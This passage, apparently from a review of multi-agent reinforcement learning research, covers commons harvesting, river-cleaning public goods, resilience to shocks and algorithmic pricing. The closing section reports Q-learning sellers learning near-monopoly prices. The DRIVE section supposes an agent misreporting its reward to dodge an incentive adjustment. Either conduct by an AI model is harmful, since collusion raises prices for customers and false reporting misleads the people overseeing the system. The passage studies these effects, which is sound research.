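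Punishment alone did not help. Players could pay one token to take two from someone else, but groups that gained this option after three periods without it collected fewer tokens than before. The researchers suggest that an unexplained fine is hard to interpret, since it could be a response to how much the player took, where, or how fast. Fined players slowed down if their group had been able to talk, but otherwise did not change their behaviour. Many players also avoided punishing others for fear of retaliation.

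This result is consistent with the orchard, where an unexplained beam saved the stock. The beam removes its target for 25 steps, which relieves the stock even if the target learns nothing. A fine leaves its target free to keep harvesting, so it protects the resource only if the target changes its behaviour.

The agents of Perolat and colleagues could establish a territory only by force, but people also created territories by other means. Janssen and Ostrom (2008), in *TURFS in the lab*, found that groups who could talk face to face made informal agreements to divide up the space and harvest more slowly. Without communication, people too depleted the resource quickly and repeatedly. Players with earlier experience of private property in the game made effective rules sooner, but mostly copied that system. Newcomers needed another round and made a wider range of rules. Janssen, Goldstone and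 colleagues, in *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons*, let players pay to change from open access to private property, and half of them did.

### Does the recovery depend on the learning method?

Recovery now looks less dependable than depletion. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, reproduced both with deep Q-learning, although in a single run. When they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a more recent method that adjusts an agent's policy directly, the agents also learned to strip the orchard but never recovered, even after prolonged training and with various settings.

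Caftory and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the data each algorithm learns from. A deep Q-network keeps learning from a store of past experience, whereas PPO learns only from recent play. Once every agent is greedy, recent play contains little except greedy harvesting and empty patches. They did not test this explanation directly, but their results show that selfish learners in this game do not always go through depletion followed by recovery.

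PPO agents can learn restraint in other conditions. In *A Sustainable Ecosystem through Emergent Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ritz, Ratke and colleagues trained two predators to hunt prey that reproduce only when no predator is near. At first the predators hunted poorly and most prey survived. They then became good enough to wipe out the prey, and finally learned to keep about two alive. These are the same three stages as in the orchard, but the predators could not stun each other. Their movements split into two patterns, slow waiting and fast hunting, which suggests that they were deliberately giving the prey time to breed.

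This is much closer to real restraint than the recovery in the orchard. But the simulations had at most three predators, so each bore a large share of the loss when the last prey died. Herding also appeared only under some conditions, and predators that faced starvation too soon did not learn it.

### Changing what the agents want

Other researchers have tried to produce restraint by changing the agents' rewards. Caftory and colleagues trained a model to predict a reward for each action from comparisons between whole episodes. If s₁ and s₂ are the total predicted rewards in two episodes, the model's probability that the first is better is

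e^(s₁)/(e^(s₁) + e^(s₂))

A program supplied the correct answer by comparing the two episodes, for instance on efficiency. The agents then learned from the predicted rewards instead of from the apples. In one version, the model learned to give a lower reward for eating an apple with no others beside it than for eating one surrounded by four. PPO agents trained on these rewards avoided the depletion that the earlier agents had caused. However, when the program compared episodes by efficiency alone, one version of the method produced an increasingly unequal harvest. The researchers had to include equality in the comparison to prevent this.

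Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, instead gave each agent some concern for the others. They trained seven PPO agents on Commons Harvest, a later version of the orchard game in which an agent loses 1 point when it fires and 50 when it is hit. Agents could see each other's actions but not each other's rewards, so each learned to predict its own rewards and used these predictions to judge how well the others were doing.

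In the most successful version of this method, an agent's update reinforced actions that left the others better off than expected. Stripping a patch worsened everyone else's prospects, so the update discouraged it. Compared with ordinary PPO agents, the group collected twice as many points and ate its apples about four times as late on average.

Agents that had access to each other's true rewards harvested even more apples, but one agent got almost all of the extra. Concern about inequality could also make outcomes worse. An agent that dislikes being behind has a reason to fire at the leader, since the leader loses 50 points from a hit and the shooter loses only 1, which narrows the gap by 49. Groups of such agents with access to true rewards either almost stopped harvesting or fired at each other, and their combined score averaged −1,935.

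Mohamed and colleagues also measured Nash welfare, a kind of average that falls sharply if any agent gets very little. On this measure, the best group in Commons Harvest was a control whose members ignored one another and only had their own rewards rescaled. In this game, the larger total harvest therefore supports their method better than any claim about fairness does. The study also covers a river-cleaning game, where the agents have to maintain a public good as well as harvest.

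### Meeting strangers

In most of these experiments, agents meet only the companions they trained with. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents more than 80 tests of how agents behave with strangers after their training ends. Some tests put a few strangers into a group of trained agents, and others put a few trained agents among a majority of strangers. A stranger that harvests greedily is one kind of shock, and other experiments impose several kinds on the same game.

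Melting Pot includes three versions of Commons Harvest. The first has open patches, like the original orchard. In the second, the apples are in rooms that an agent can defend alone, so it can protect its own supply. In the third, each room takes two agents to defend, and they have to cooperate both to guard it and to avoid overharvesting its apples.

Another kind of test fills the group with copies of a single agent to show how the group would fare if everyone behaved that way. In other groups, an agent may do well because it is the only one guarding a territory or the only one firing.

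Across the whole collection, agents trained to maximise the group's total reward often did worse in unfamiliar situations than agents trained to maximise their own. One plausible reason in a commons is that an agent trained with others that don't overharvest has never needed to protect the apples it leaves behind.

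## Cleaning a river: why selfish agents neglect a public good

In the game Cleanup, agents have to do unrewarded work before any apples grow, whereas in the orchard they could keep the apples growing by picking fewer of them. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) used Cleanup in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* to study a public good that agents provide through a long series of movements instead of a single contribution to a shared pot.

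### A polluted river and an empty field

Five agents share a map with a river and a separate field where apples can grow. An agent gets 1 point for each apple it eats and nothing for cleaning. At each step, new waste has a 50% chance of appearing in the river, until waste covers 40% of it. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and at 40% they stop growing. Every episode starts with the river just past this limit, so no agent can earn anything until someone cleans.

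To clean, an agent has to go to the river and fire a beam at nearby waste, while the others can stay in the field and eat. Agents can also fine each other. The agent that issues the fine loses 1 point, and its target loses 50.

Since waste appears about every second step, the group has to remove about one piece every two steps to hold the waste at any level below the limit. Keeping the river clean therefore takes no more work than keeping it nearly saturated, once the initial cleanup is done.

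Agents in the orchard did well even when they wandered at random, but in Cleanup a group that never cleans gets nothing. Cleaning is also hard to learn, because the resulting apples appear later, in another part of the map, and other agents may eat most of them.

Hughes and colleagues checked the incentives by removing some agents' ability to clean and giving the rest a small reward for the group's success. They found that as long as some agents clean, an agent gets more reward by staying in the field. But Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) point out in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that even the exploited cleaners get more reward than anyone does when nobody cleans. This resembles the volunteer game in *Coopshift*, where each player wants somebody else to do the job. If so, part of the problem is that selfish agents fail to discover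 that cleaning would benefit even them.

### What selfish learners do

The ordinary learners in the 2018 study used A3C, an actor–critic method, and never reached a good outcome for the group. More recent algorithms do somewhat better. Mohamed and colleagues trained groups of five selfish PPO agents, which collected an average of 248 apples per episode. The 95% confidence interval was ±198 apples, so some groups must have cleaned far more than others.

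One agent in a selfish pair can still learn to clean the river. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) trained two agents in a version where the cleaning beam failed half the time, in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*. In all ten runs with selfish learners, one did the cleaning and the other only ate. These pairs collected 0.12 apples per step, compared with 0.31 for pairs trained with a method that usually led both to clean.

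### Disliking unequal rewards

Hughes and colleagues changed what the agents want, using a model of inequity aversion by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. In a group of N players, player i's utility is

rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where rᵢ is its own reward and the sums run over the other players j. The α term penalises being behind others, and the β term penalises being ahead of them.

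In the earlier public goods game with four players and a pot that doubles, a lone holdout earns 15 and the others earn 5 each, so the holdout's utility is 15 − 10β. If it contributed, it would earn 10, like everyone else, so it does better to contribute when β is above 0.5.

The required β rises as fewer of the others contribute. With α at zero, it is 0.75 if two of the other three contribute and 1.5 if only one does. If none do, no value of β is high enough, because a player that contributes nothing isn't ahead of anyone. Disliking being ahead can therefore sustain existing contributions, but it gives nobody a reason to contribute first. Disliking being behind makes contributing first even less attractive, since a lone contributor ends up 10 behind everyone else.

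In Cleanup, rewards arrive at different times, so a comparison at a single step says little about who is ahead. The agents instead compare running totals, in which older rewards gradually fade:

eⱼ(now) = γλ eⱼ(one step ago) + rⱼ(now)

Here λ sets how quickly they fade. The penalty applies at every step while an agent's lead lasts, so even with a small β the total can exceed the reward for an apple. If γλ were 0.975, for example, the penalties for a lead of one apple over everyone else would total about 40β. Hughes and colleagues got their best results with β = 0.05, which would make that total 2 points.

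When all five agents disliked being ahead, two of them cleaned steadily and the group's harvest rose well above that of selfish learners. The penalty for being ahead helps partly because it is immediate, whereas the benefits of cleaning come later. When the researchers delayed the penalty, the improvement disappeared. A few averse agents were not enough. Hughes and colleagues concluded that nearly the whole group had to share the aversion, because selfish members exploit those who have it.

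Agents that disliked being behind did not improve results in Cleanup. They had a reason to fine whoever was ahead, but a fine doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In the orchard game, one such agent among five was enough to improve results, because it fined greedy harvesters as they overharvested.

Later experiments make inequity aversion look less dependable. In Wei and colleagues' study, inequity-averse pairs collected 0.14 apples per step, barely more than selfish pairs. Inequality fell mainly because the free-rider left some apples for the cleaner, not because anyone cleaned more. Agents did better when they gave weight to their partner's expected future reward as well as to equality. Both partners then cleaned in nine of ten runs, compared with two of ten for inequity aversion. More weight on the partner's reward increased total cleaning, while more weight on equality mostly divided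 the work more evenly. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) also reports that both selfish and inequity-averse learners did badly in a four-agent version, where two agents always started near the apples and two near the waste.

### Rewarding influence

Jaques and colleagues tried a reward that makes no mention of fairness. An agent k receives extra reward when its action changes what another agent j is likely to do:

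influence of k on j = Σ p(aⱼ | aₖ) ln [ p(aⱼ | aₖ) / p(aⱼ) ]

The sum runs over j's possible actions aⱼ. The first probability takes k's actual action into account, and p(aⱼ) is an average over all the actions k might have taken. Suppose j either heads for the field or stays at the river. It would normally head for the field half the time, but does so 80% of the time after k's move. The influence is then about 0.19. If k's move made no difference to j, the influence would be 0.

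The researchers tested three versions, with these final scores for groups of five in Cleanup:

| Agents | Collective reward |
|---|---|
| Ordinary A3C | 89 |
| Influence through messages | 166 |
| Influence through actions | 190 |
| Inequity aversion (earlier result) | 275 |
| Influence estimated from a learned model of the others | 392 |

Only the version that needed the least information did better than inequity aversion. Its agents saw one another's actions but not their rewards or policies.

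The influence reward seems to have worked by spreading information. In one run with a single influence-seeking agent, that agent moved only to go after apples. An agent at the river couldn't see the field, but it could tell from the influence-seeking agent's movements whether any apples had grown. However, an agent can also influence others by getting in their way, and Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may not lead to cooperation in every game.

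### Paying the cleaners

Agents can also reward each other, which could make cleaning worthwhile even for a selfish agent. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021) found in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* that such arrangements tend to break down. All the apple eaters benefit when somebody rewards the cleaners, but each would rather leave that to another eater. This is a second-order social dilemma, a dilemma over who gives up reward to solve the first one.

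Researchers worked out the incentives in a simpler game where players can give up 0.35 in reward to punish a defector. A player who contributes to the public good but never punishes gets the same benefits as one who does both, and keeps 0.35 more for every defector, so learners gradually stop punishing. Once nobody punishes, defecting again earns more than contributing, and contributions collapse too.

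An earlier method called LIO, in which agents learn what rewards to give each other, reached cooperation within 2 million steps in a three-agent Cleanup but did less well in larger groups. Dong and colleagues added a term to the learning rule that pushes agents with similar behavior in the game to give similar rewards and punishments. If one eater rewards the cleaners, the other eaters then tend to reward them too. In a group of five, cooperation fluctuated at first and became stable after about 3.9 million steps, with three agents eating and rewarding the other two for cleaning.

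Two features of the design made this easier. The giver gave up only a tenth of what the recipient got, so most of the money was newly created rather than transferred. The researchers also excluded received payments from the signal that agents used to learn whom to pay. When these payments were included, agents learned to reward each other constantly, regardless of what anyone was doing.

### The strongest recent results

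The work on influence and payments dates from 2018 to 2021. The 2026 experiments by Mohamed and colleagues reached much larger harvests, although their main tests let agents see the whole map, whereas the agents of Hughes and colleagues saw only 15 by 15 squares. These are averages over eight runs with groups of five:

| What the agents care about | Apples per episode | Poorest agent's share |
|---|---|---|
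| Own reward only | 248 | 5 |
| Inequality, using true rewards | 964 | 96 |
| Others' gains, using true rewards | 1,530 | 0 |
| Others' gains, using predicted rewards | 1,286 | 83 |
| Inequality, using predicted rewards and expected future gains | 1,353 | 252 |

The agents that cared about others' true rewards harvested the most, but two of them did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest ate nothing. Another group that used true rewards averaged 1,710 apples and also left one agent with none. Years earlier, Jaques and colleagues had trained agents to maximise the group's reward, and every solution that scored more than 20 points also left at least one agent with nothing.

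The last group in the table shared both the apples and the work almost equally. The look-ahead to future gains probably contributed more to this than reward prediction did. An agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one cleaning the river, although apples will soon grow for the cleaner too. When they compare only past rewards, strongly inequity-averse agents stop eating to avoid getting ahead. Adding expected gains removes most of this false gap, and it doubled the harvest of the agents that used predicted rewards. The inequity-averse agents with true rewards had no look-ahead, so the comparison doesn't show that predicted rewards work better than true ones.

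The look-ahead also failed when agents could see only 15 by 15 squares. The same kind of group then harvested nothing, because its members misjudged the prospects of agents outside their view. With the same limited view, agents that used predicted rewards to value others' gains still harvested about 1,280 apples. Caftory and colleagues tested their version of reward prediction only in the orchard, so their results add no evidence about Cleanup.

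### Is it still the same dilemma?

These agents cooperate after a designer has changed their reward function. In the four-player example, an agent with a β of 0.6 earns less money by contributing when the others do, but its utility, which also counts inequity, is higher. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which an agent's best reply is to contribute if the others contribute and to hold out if they hold out. The success of inequity aversion in Cleanup is therefore not evidence that selfish learners will cooperate. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) similarly treats cooperation between agents that run programs optimised for the group as a product of the joint optimisation, not as an equilibrium between self-interested agents.

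Hughes and colleagues could reply that people are not purely selfish either. In experiments where one person decides how much money to share with an anonymous stranger, most offer between 10% and 50%. In a similar test the researchers built with apples, agents that disliked being ahead gave some away, even though this could only lower their score. If the aim is to explain how people manage shared work, it would be stranger to leave such motives out than to include them.

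This is a good reason to study social motives, but it doesn't show that the formula describes the right one. Fehr and Schmidt argued that people mind being behind more than being ahead, though the experimental support is mixed. In Cleanup, only the aversion to being ahead helped. People may also clean for other reasons, such as wanting a good reputation, which *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) studies in a version of the same game. An engineer who controls every agent can ignore this argument and choose the rewards that work best.

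### Cleaners among free-riders

An engineer who controls only some of the agents has a harder problem. A cleaner usually collects fewer apples than a free-rider in the same group. If owners replaced their lowest-scoring agents with copies of the highest-scoring ones, the cleaners would disappear first, even though everyone would then be worse off. Groups with cleaners outperform groups without them, so the result could be different if owners compared whole groups. Hughes and colleagues left open whether inequity aversion could evolve among learning agents, and Mohamed and colleagues gave all members of a group the same kind of preference.

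The closest recent evidence comes from *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which put five LLM agents in a version of Cleanup where they also had to discover which tools remove which kinds of waste. In teams of copies of one model, fewer agents cleaned as trials went on. In a mixed team of five different models, one cooperative agent kept the apples growing for everyone, though this lowered its own score.

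So a single willing cleaner can be enough for the group, at least over five trials of up to 400 steps. But that experiment didn't remove or retrain agents that scored badly. Payments could protect cleaners from such selection by making up for the apples they miss. A newcomer that ate without paying would still have an advantage over the eaters who paid.

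## Harvesting under shocks: does the group recover?

In the orchard and at the river, apples ran out only because of what the agents did or failed to do. Outside shocks, such as disease in a fishery, can also deplete a stock. *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues, 2024) defines cooperative resilience as a group's ability to anticipate, prepare for, resist and recover from events that threaten its joint welfare. A resilient group may also change how it works as a result. The same research group has since used its measure of resilience to compare people with language models and to design rewards for learning agents.

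### Scoring the decline and the recovery

The measure compares runs that include a shock with runs that don't. Researchers record several indicators of the group's welfare over time in both kinds of run. Typical indicators are the apples eaten, the apples left, inequality, and hunger (how long agents go between apples). Every indicator has to rise with welfare, or a hungrier group would get a higher score, so researchers need to convert inequality into equality and hunger into its opposite.

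The period after the shock has two parts, a decline to the indicator's lowest point and a recovery from there to the end. For each part, the researchers divide the area under the disrupted curve by the area under the undisturbed one. This gives a ratio F for the decline and a ratio G for the recovery. If the shock comes at step t, the decline lasts d steps and the recovery lasts r steps, the score is

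(t + F × d + G × r)/(t + d + r)

Suppose an undisturbed orchard holds 10 apples on average throughout a run of 1,000 steps. In the disrupted run, a shock removes some apples at step 200, and the stock reaches its lowest point at step 300. It averages 5 apples during the decline and 8 from then on, so F is 0.5 and G is 0.8. The stock's score is

(200 + 0.5 × 100 + 0.8 × 700)/1,000 = 0.81

A stock that the shock didn't affect would score 1. The steps before the shock count in full, so later shocks look milder. If every apple vanished permanently, the stock would score 0.2 for a shock at step 200 and 0.8 for a shock at step 800.

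The overall score is the harmonic mean of the indicators' scores, which a single low value pulls down sharply. If the other three indicators scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, the result would be

4/(1/0.81 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.4) = 0.67

compared with 0.75 for an ordinary average. A group therefore can't make up for severe hunger by keeping plenty of apples on the trees.

A 2026 paper by the same researchers prints the formula differently. It adds up the ratio of the two curves over every step and then multiplies by the duration again. In the example above, a group that the shock didn't affect would then score (200 + 100² + 700²)/1,000, or about 500, although the paper says that such a group scores 1, as it does under the 2024 formula. The average scores in the 2026 paper are also below 1, so the researchers presumably calculated them with ratios like those in the 2024 version.

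When several shocks follow one another, the 2024 method also rewards improvement. It combines the scores J₁ and J₂ for two successive shocks as

(J₁ + J₂)/2 × (1 + J₂ − J₁)

and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A group that scores 0.6 and then 0.8 gets 0.84, while one that scores 0.8 and then 0.6 gets only 0.56.

### The first tests

The 2024 study used Commons Harvest, the later version of the orchard game. Some groups consisted of agents trained with PPO and rewarded only for eating apples, and others of agents run by the language model GPT-4. In nine scenarios, one to three shocks removed each apple with a probability of 30%, 50% or 70%, always leaving at least one on each tree. Resilience generally fell as the shocks became larger or more frequent, more steeply for the GPT-4 groups. In three further scenarios, two greedy bots joined the group temporarily, and the GPT-4 groups scored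 higher than the PPO groups.

Oddly, with the mildest removals, the PPO groups scored higher after three shocks than after two. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues attribute this to the reward for improvement, which is meant to capture learning from earlier shocks. But these agents had finished training, and their simple networks had no memory of what happened earlier in a run. If they did better on a later shock, the more likely reasons are its timing, the state of the orchard or chance.

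The comparison between the two kinds of agent has a similar problem, because each group's score is relative to its own undisturbed runs. The GPT-4 agents harvested quickly and paid little attention to how many apples were left. Greedy newcomers do less damage to a group that would have stripped its trees anyway, so a high score doesn't show that the group managed the orchard well.

### People and GPT-4 on a common scale

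*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents, each with and without communication. All groups faced apple removals and a bot that overharvested throughout. The study measured every group against the same baseline, which for each indicator was the median of the typical levels in the four conditions.

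On this common scale, people were more resilient than GPT-4 agents. Talking made only a modest difference to people, but it helped the GPT-4 agents considerably, except when the shocks were both large and frequent. People and agents harvested at similar rates, and the researchers think the main difference was that people left the last apples on a tree while GPT-4 agents tended to eat them. The human players had been told in their instructions that a tree without apples disappears for good.

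The researchers then gave the human groups a harder orchard, with slower regrowth and runs of 1,000 steps, four times as long as before. On average, about a quarter of the apples and 60% of the trees survived. The researchers did not test GPT-4 on this orchard, because its groups had already emptied the easier one within 250 steps. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the gap between it and people is weak evidence about current models. Every group faced the scenarios in order of increasing severity, so practice may have helped people cope with the harshest shocks.

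### Inferring a reward from ranked runs

A resilience score can also serve as a training goal. In *Learning Reward Functions for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) used such a score to work out what agents should be rewarded for. Their orchard was an 8 × 8 grid with two agents and one tree of 16 apples. The apples grew back faster when more of them remained.

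The researchers began with 500 runs in which both agents moved at random for 1,000 steps. At step 500, a shock removed some of the apples but left at least one. They scored each run for resilience and ranked the runs. Neither agent was trying to conserve apples, so the higher-ranked runs were those where random movement happened to leave the group better off.

The next step was to find a reward function that would give higher totals to the higher-ranked runs. In the version that worked best, the reward for a state s of the orchard is a weighted sum of six features φ:

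R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w₆φ₆(s) + b

The features are the number of apples left, each agent's distance from the nearest apple, the difference between those two distances, and the density of apples around each agent. The researchers designed the features by hand, and the ranking determined the weights. For each pair of runs, the learning procedure imposes a penalty of

max(0, δ − (total reward of the better run − total reward of the worse run))

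where δ is the margin by which the better run should win. If δ is 1 and the totals are 12.4 and 12, the penalty is 0.6. The procedure adjusts the weights to make the sum of these penalties as small as possible. The researchers also tried the probability formula that Caftory and colleagues used in their orchard, as well as rewards based on the raw state or a neural network.

Finally, they trained new agents with PPO on the inferred reward. Some agents received only this reward, which was the same for both members of the pair. Others received a hybrid reward, which added a personal reward for eating apples.

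Several versions achieved high resilience by hardly harvesting, so the researchers also looked for high rewards, stable results and few runs in which the agents ate the last apple. The hybrid reward with hand-made features did best overall.

### Three shocks in one run

The main test lasted up to 5,000 steps and included three shocks:

| Step | Shock |
|---|---|
| 1,250 | Some of the apples disappear |
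| From 2,500 | Apples grow back more slowly for a time |
| 3,750 to 3,900 | One agent loses control and moves at random |

The researchers ran 500 such episodes for each method. Agents with the hybrid reward ate the last apple in 13.2% of episodes, far less often than random agents, ordinary PPO agents or agents trained with QMIX. QMIX trains agents as a team by combining their individual value estimates into one for the group. The hybrid agents also collected the most apples, and their orchard usually lasted until the end.

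The two PPO agents crowded into the same corner and competed for the same apples. With the hybrid reward, one agent roamed widely while the other stayed near the right-hand edge and harvested there.

The hybrid agents had significantly higher resilience scores than random and PPO agents, but not significantly higher scores than QMIX agents, even though they harvested more and kept the orchard going for longer. The reward inferred from resilience rankings therefore improved the harvest and the survival of the stock more clearly than it improved resilience. This may be partly because a group with a poor undisturbed harvest has less to lose.

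The comparison somewhat favours the hybrid agents for two reasons. The researchers had chosen this version partly because it rarely ate the last apple, and QMIX had difficulty with the game. When each apple was worth 1 point, QMIX's agents drifted to areas without apples, so the researchers raised the reward to 10 points. The study did not include more recent methods for teaching cooperation, which might have done better.

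### Four agents and three trees

A second test used a 16 × 16 grid with four agents and three trees. A tree disappeared permanently once the agents had eaten all its apples, and regrowth could not bring the total number of apples above 16. The researchers inferred new weights from 400 random runs, then tested the agents in 50 episodes of up to 2,000 steps. In each episode, they removed apples once, at step 300.

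| | Hybrid reward | Ordinary PPO | Random movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience score | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Apples eaten | 22.9 | 16.7 | 14.5 |
| Average length in steps | 1,923 | 1,450 | 760 |
| Episodes in which the last apple was eaten | 6 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

The gain in resilience over PPO was not significant this time, because scores varied widely between episodes. The increases in episode length and harvest size were significant, and the fall from 25 depletions to 6 is unlikely to be due to chance. These results are good evidence that the hybrid reward helps agents preserve a stock, but weaker evidence that they recover better after losing part of it.

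### What the method needs

The hand-made features account for much of the good behaviour. An agent whose reward depends on how many apples surround it has a direct reason not to eat them all. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues argue that the features alone do not produce good behaviour and that the ranking is needed to find suitable weights. They also suspect that the more general versions, which had to find their own features, did worse because 500 runs gave them too little data.

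How much the shocks contributed is also uncertain. Caftory and colleagues obtained their reward for restraint from shock-free episodes ranked by total harvest. A useful control would give the 2026 agents the same six features but weights inferred from runs without shocks.

Both the agents and the scoring method had access to the full state of the grid, whereas real fishers cannot count every fish. The scoring method also needs the exact time of each shock, which the agents don't receive, to separate the decline from what came before. Anyone applying the method to a real system would first have to detect when the shock began, which is harder for a slow decline in regrowth than for a sudden loss.

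The method would need more computation for larger groups. The number of possible comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of runs, and 500 runs already give 124,750 pairs. With only two or four agents, each also bears a large share of the loss when the stock runs out, as in the experiments with two or three predators.

### Familiar shocks and new ones

Two of the three shocks in the main test, slower regrowth and a malfunctioning agent, were new. The third, the removal of apples, was the same kind of event that had shaped the rankings, although it came at a different step. The study reports combined results for the whole sequence, so a good result could come mostly from the shock that the method already covered.

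A group that copes with one kind of disturbance may not cope with another. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested trained teams under several kinds of uncertainty and found, for example, that a team that withstands random errors in every member's actions may fail when a single member gets faulty observations. The agents in these tasks all shared a goal, so they had no temptation to defect. In a commons, a shock can also change how tempting it is to defect, for instance by making the remaining apples scarce enough to fight over.

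A fairer test of adaptation would change conditions in ways the agents could not have prepared for. Guo and colleagues do something similar in their benchmark for language models, which varies the layout and hidden rules between episodes. Agents have to work out the current rules from experience, but the rules do not change during a harvest.

### Recovery with and without further learning

An agent that has stopped learning can still respond to a shock if its policy makes its harvest depend on the stock. The four fishers in the earlier example emptied their lake because they kept taking 4 tonnes each after disease had cut the stock to 50 tonnes. If they had followed the rule "take 4 tonnes if the lake holds at least 80, and otherwise nothing", they would have skipped three harvests while the stock grew by a fifth each time, to 60, 72 and then 86.4 tonnes, before fishing again.

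The tests in the 2024 and 2026 studies show whether training produced a policy that also works after a shock. If agents keep learning after the shock, the outcome depends on how fast they learn and what they learn from the new conditions. More learning doesn't always help, because agents can learn to defect. In Wolfe and Plotkin's populations, a small shock could start a decline from which learners with equal learning rates never recovered.

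Keren, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2021), in *Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent AI*, tested agents that did keep learning. They trained groups with A3C until the groups performed reasonably well, then added walls, moved apples or changed the agents' starting positions, and continued training. They measured resilience as the group's reward after the shock divided by its reward before. Agents in some groups could send each other simple symbols, and they learned to choose symbols that would have made recent events less surprising for the group as a whole.

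| Game and group | Reward before the shock | Share kept after a small shock | Share kept after the largest shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, no messages | 3.6 | 62% | 6% |
| Cleanup, with messages | 11.4 | 77% | 27% |
| Harvest, no messages | 128 | 64% | 25% |
| Harvest, with messages | 187 | 81% | 36% |

After the largest shock in Cleanup, the group with messages still earned about 3.1, nearly as much as the silent group had earned before any shock. Three other forms of communication also raised resilience in both games. However, the groups with these messages were already doing better before the shocks. Messages that help agents learn an unfamiliar map may help them learn any map, so the experiment can't show that communication specifically helps recovery.

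Keren and colleagues warn that their measure can rate a bad group as resilient, because a shock barely affects agents that never do anything useful. The version published in 2025, *Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent RL* by Shraga, Azran and colleagues, adds a definition that accounts for the best possible result in each environment. Suppose new walls cut the highest possible harvest from 100 apples to 50, and a group's own harvest falls from 80 to 40. The group's resilience is 0.5 by the first measure, because it lost half its harvest, but 1 by the new one, because it still achieves 80% of what is possible. The new measure is fairer to the agents, but it requires the best possible result, which is rarely known in a complex game.

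### When the payoffs change

A shock can also alter rewards without touching the stock. If the price of fish rises tenfold, the dilemma remains the same, but a fine that used to deter overfishing may become too small. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, studied this problem in agents that were still learning. They used a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs to you:

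| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | −1 | −3 |
| You defect | 0 | −2 |

In one earlier method, agents reward each other's cooperation with tokens of a fixed value. For these payoffs, a token has to be worth at least 1 to make cooperation worthwhile. If all the payoffs become ten times as large, the token has to be worth at least 10, so a group still using the old value loses its incentive to cooperate. LIO, in which agents learn what rewards to give each other, also produced high cooperation with the original payoffs but did worse when their scale changed.

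Altmann and colleagues propose DRIVE, a method that bases the incentive on the difference between the agents' own rewards. An agent that does at least as well as it expected tells its neighbours what reward it received. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own recent average, and the two agents adjust their rewards by the difference.

Suppose one agent defects and gets 0, while its partner cooperates and has been averaging −3. DRIVE adds the difference, −3, to the defector's reward and subtracts it from the cooperator's, so the defector ends up with −3 and the cooperator with 0. A player facing a cooperator now gets −1 by cooperating and −3 by defecting, and a player facing a defector gets 0 by cooperating and −2 by defecting, so cooperation is better in both cases. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten would also multiply the adjustment by ten, so cooperation would still be better.

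In the experiments, DRIVE kept agents cooperating after changes in reward that made the other methods fail, including in more complex games. It guarantees that cooperating earns agents more than defecting, but not that they will learn to cooperate. It also depends on agents reporting their rewards truthfully and accepting the adjustment. A defector that reported −2 instead of 0 would lose only 1 point instead of 3. If it could avoid the adjustment, it would again earn more by defecting against a cooperator than by cooperating.

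## Pricing algorithms: cooperation between sellers

Sellers that compete on price are in a social dilemma. Each can win customers by undercutting the others, but all earn less when everyone does it. For them, cooperating means keeping prices high, at their customers' expense. The dilemma also exists outside the laboratory. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a study which found that more than a third of the vendors in a sample of best-selling Amazon items had already automated their pricing in 2015.

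Calvano and colleagues let Q-learners set prices in a simulated market. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to supply. If there are 100 potential customers, the number who buy from seller i at price pᵢ is

100 × e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / (1 + e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25))

The 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying nothing. In a single round, the Nash equilibrium is for both sellers to charge about 1.47, the competitive price. Their joint profit is highest at about 1.92, the price a monopolist owning both would choose. The formula gives these profits to you:

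| | The other charges 1.92 | The other charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| You charge 1.92 | 34 | 12 |
| You charge 1.47 | 37 | 22 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, with the high price as cooperation.

### Q-learners as sellers

Each learner chose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. It remembered both sellers' prices from the previous round, so its Q-table covered 225 situations with 3,375 entries. The discount factor was 0.95, and the exploration rate fell gradually from 1 towards zero. A run ended when neither learner's policy had changed for 100,000 rounds.

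Calvano and colleagues measured the result on a scale between competition and monopoly:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit)/(monopoly profit − competitive profit)

In the main experiment, the profit gain averaged 85% over 1,000 runs. With the figures above, that means a profit of about 32 a round for each seller. The gain stayed between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning and exploration settings.

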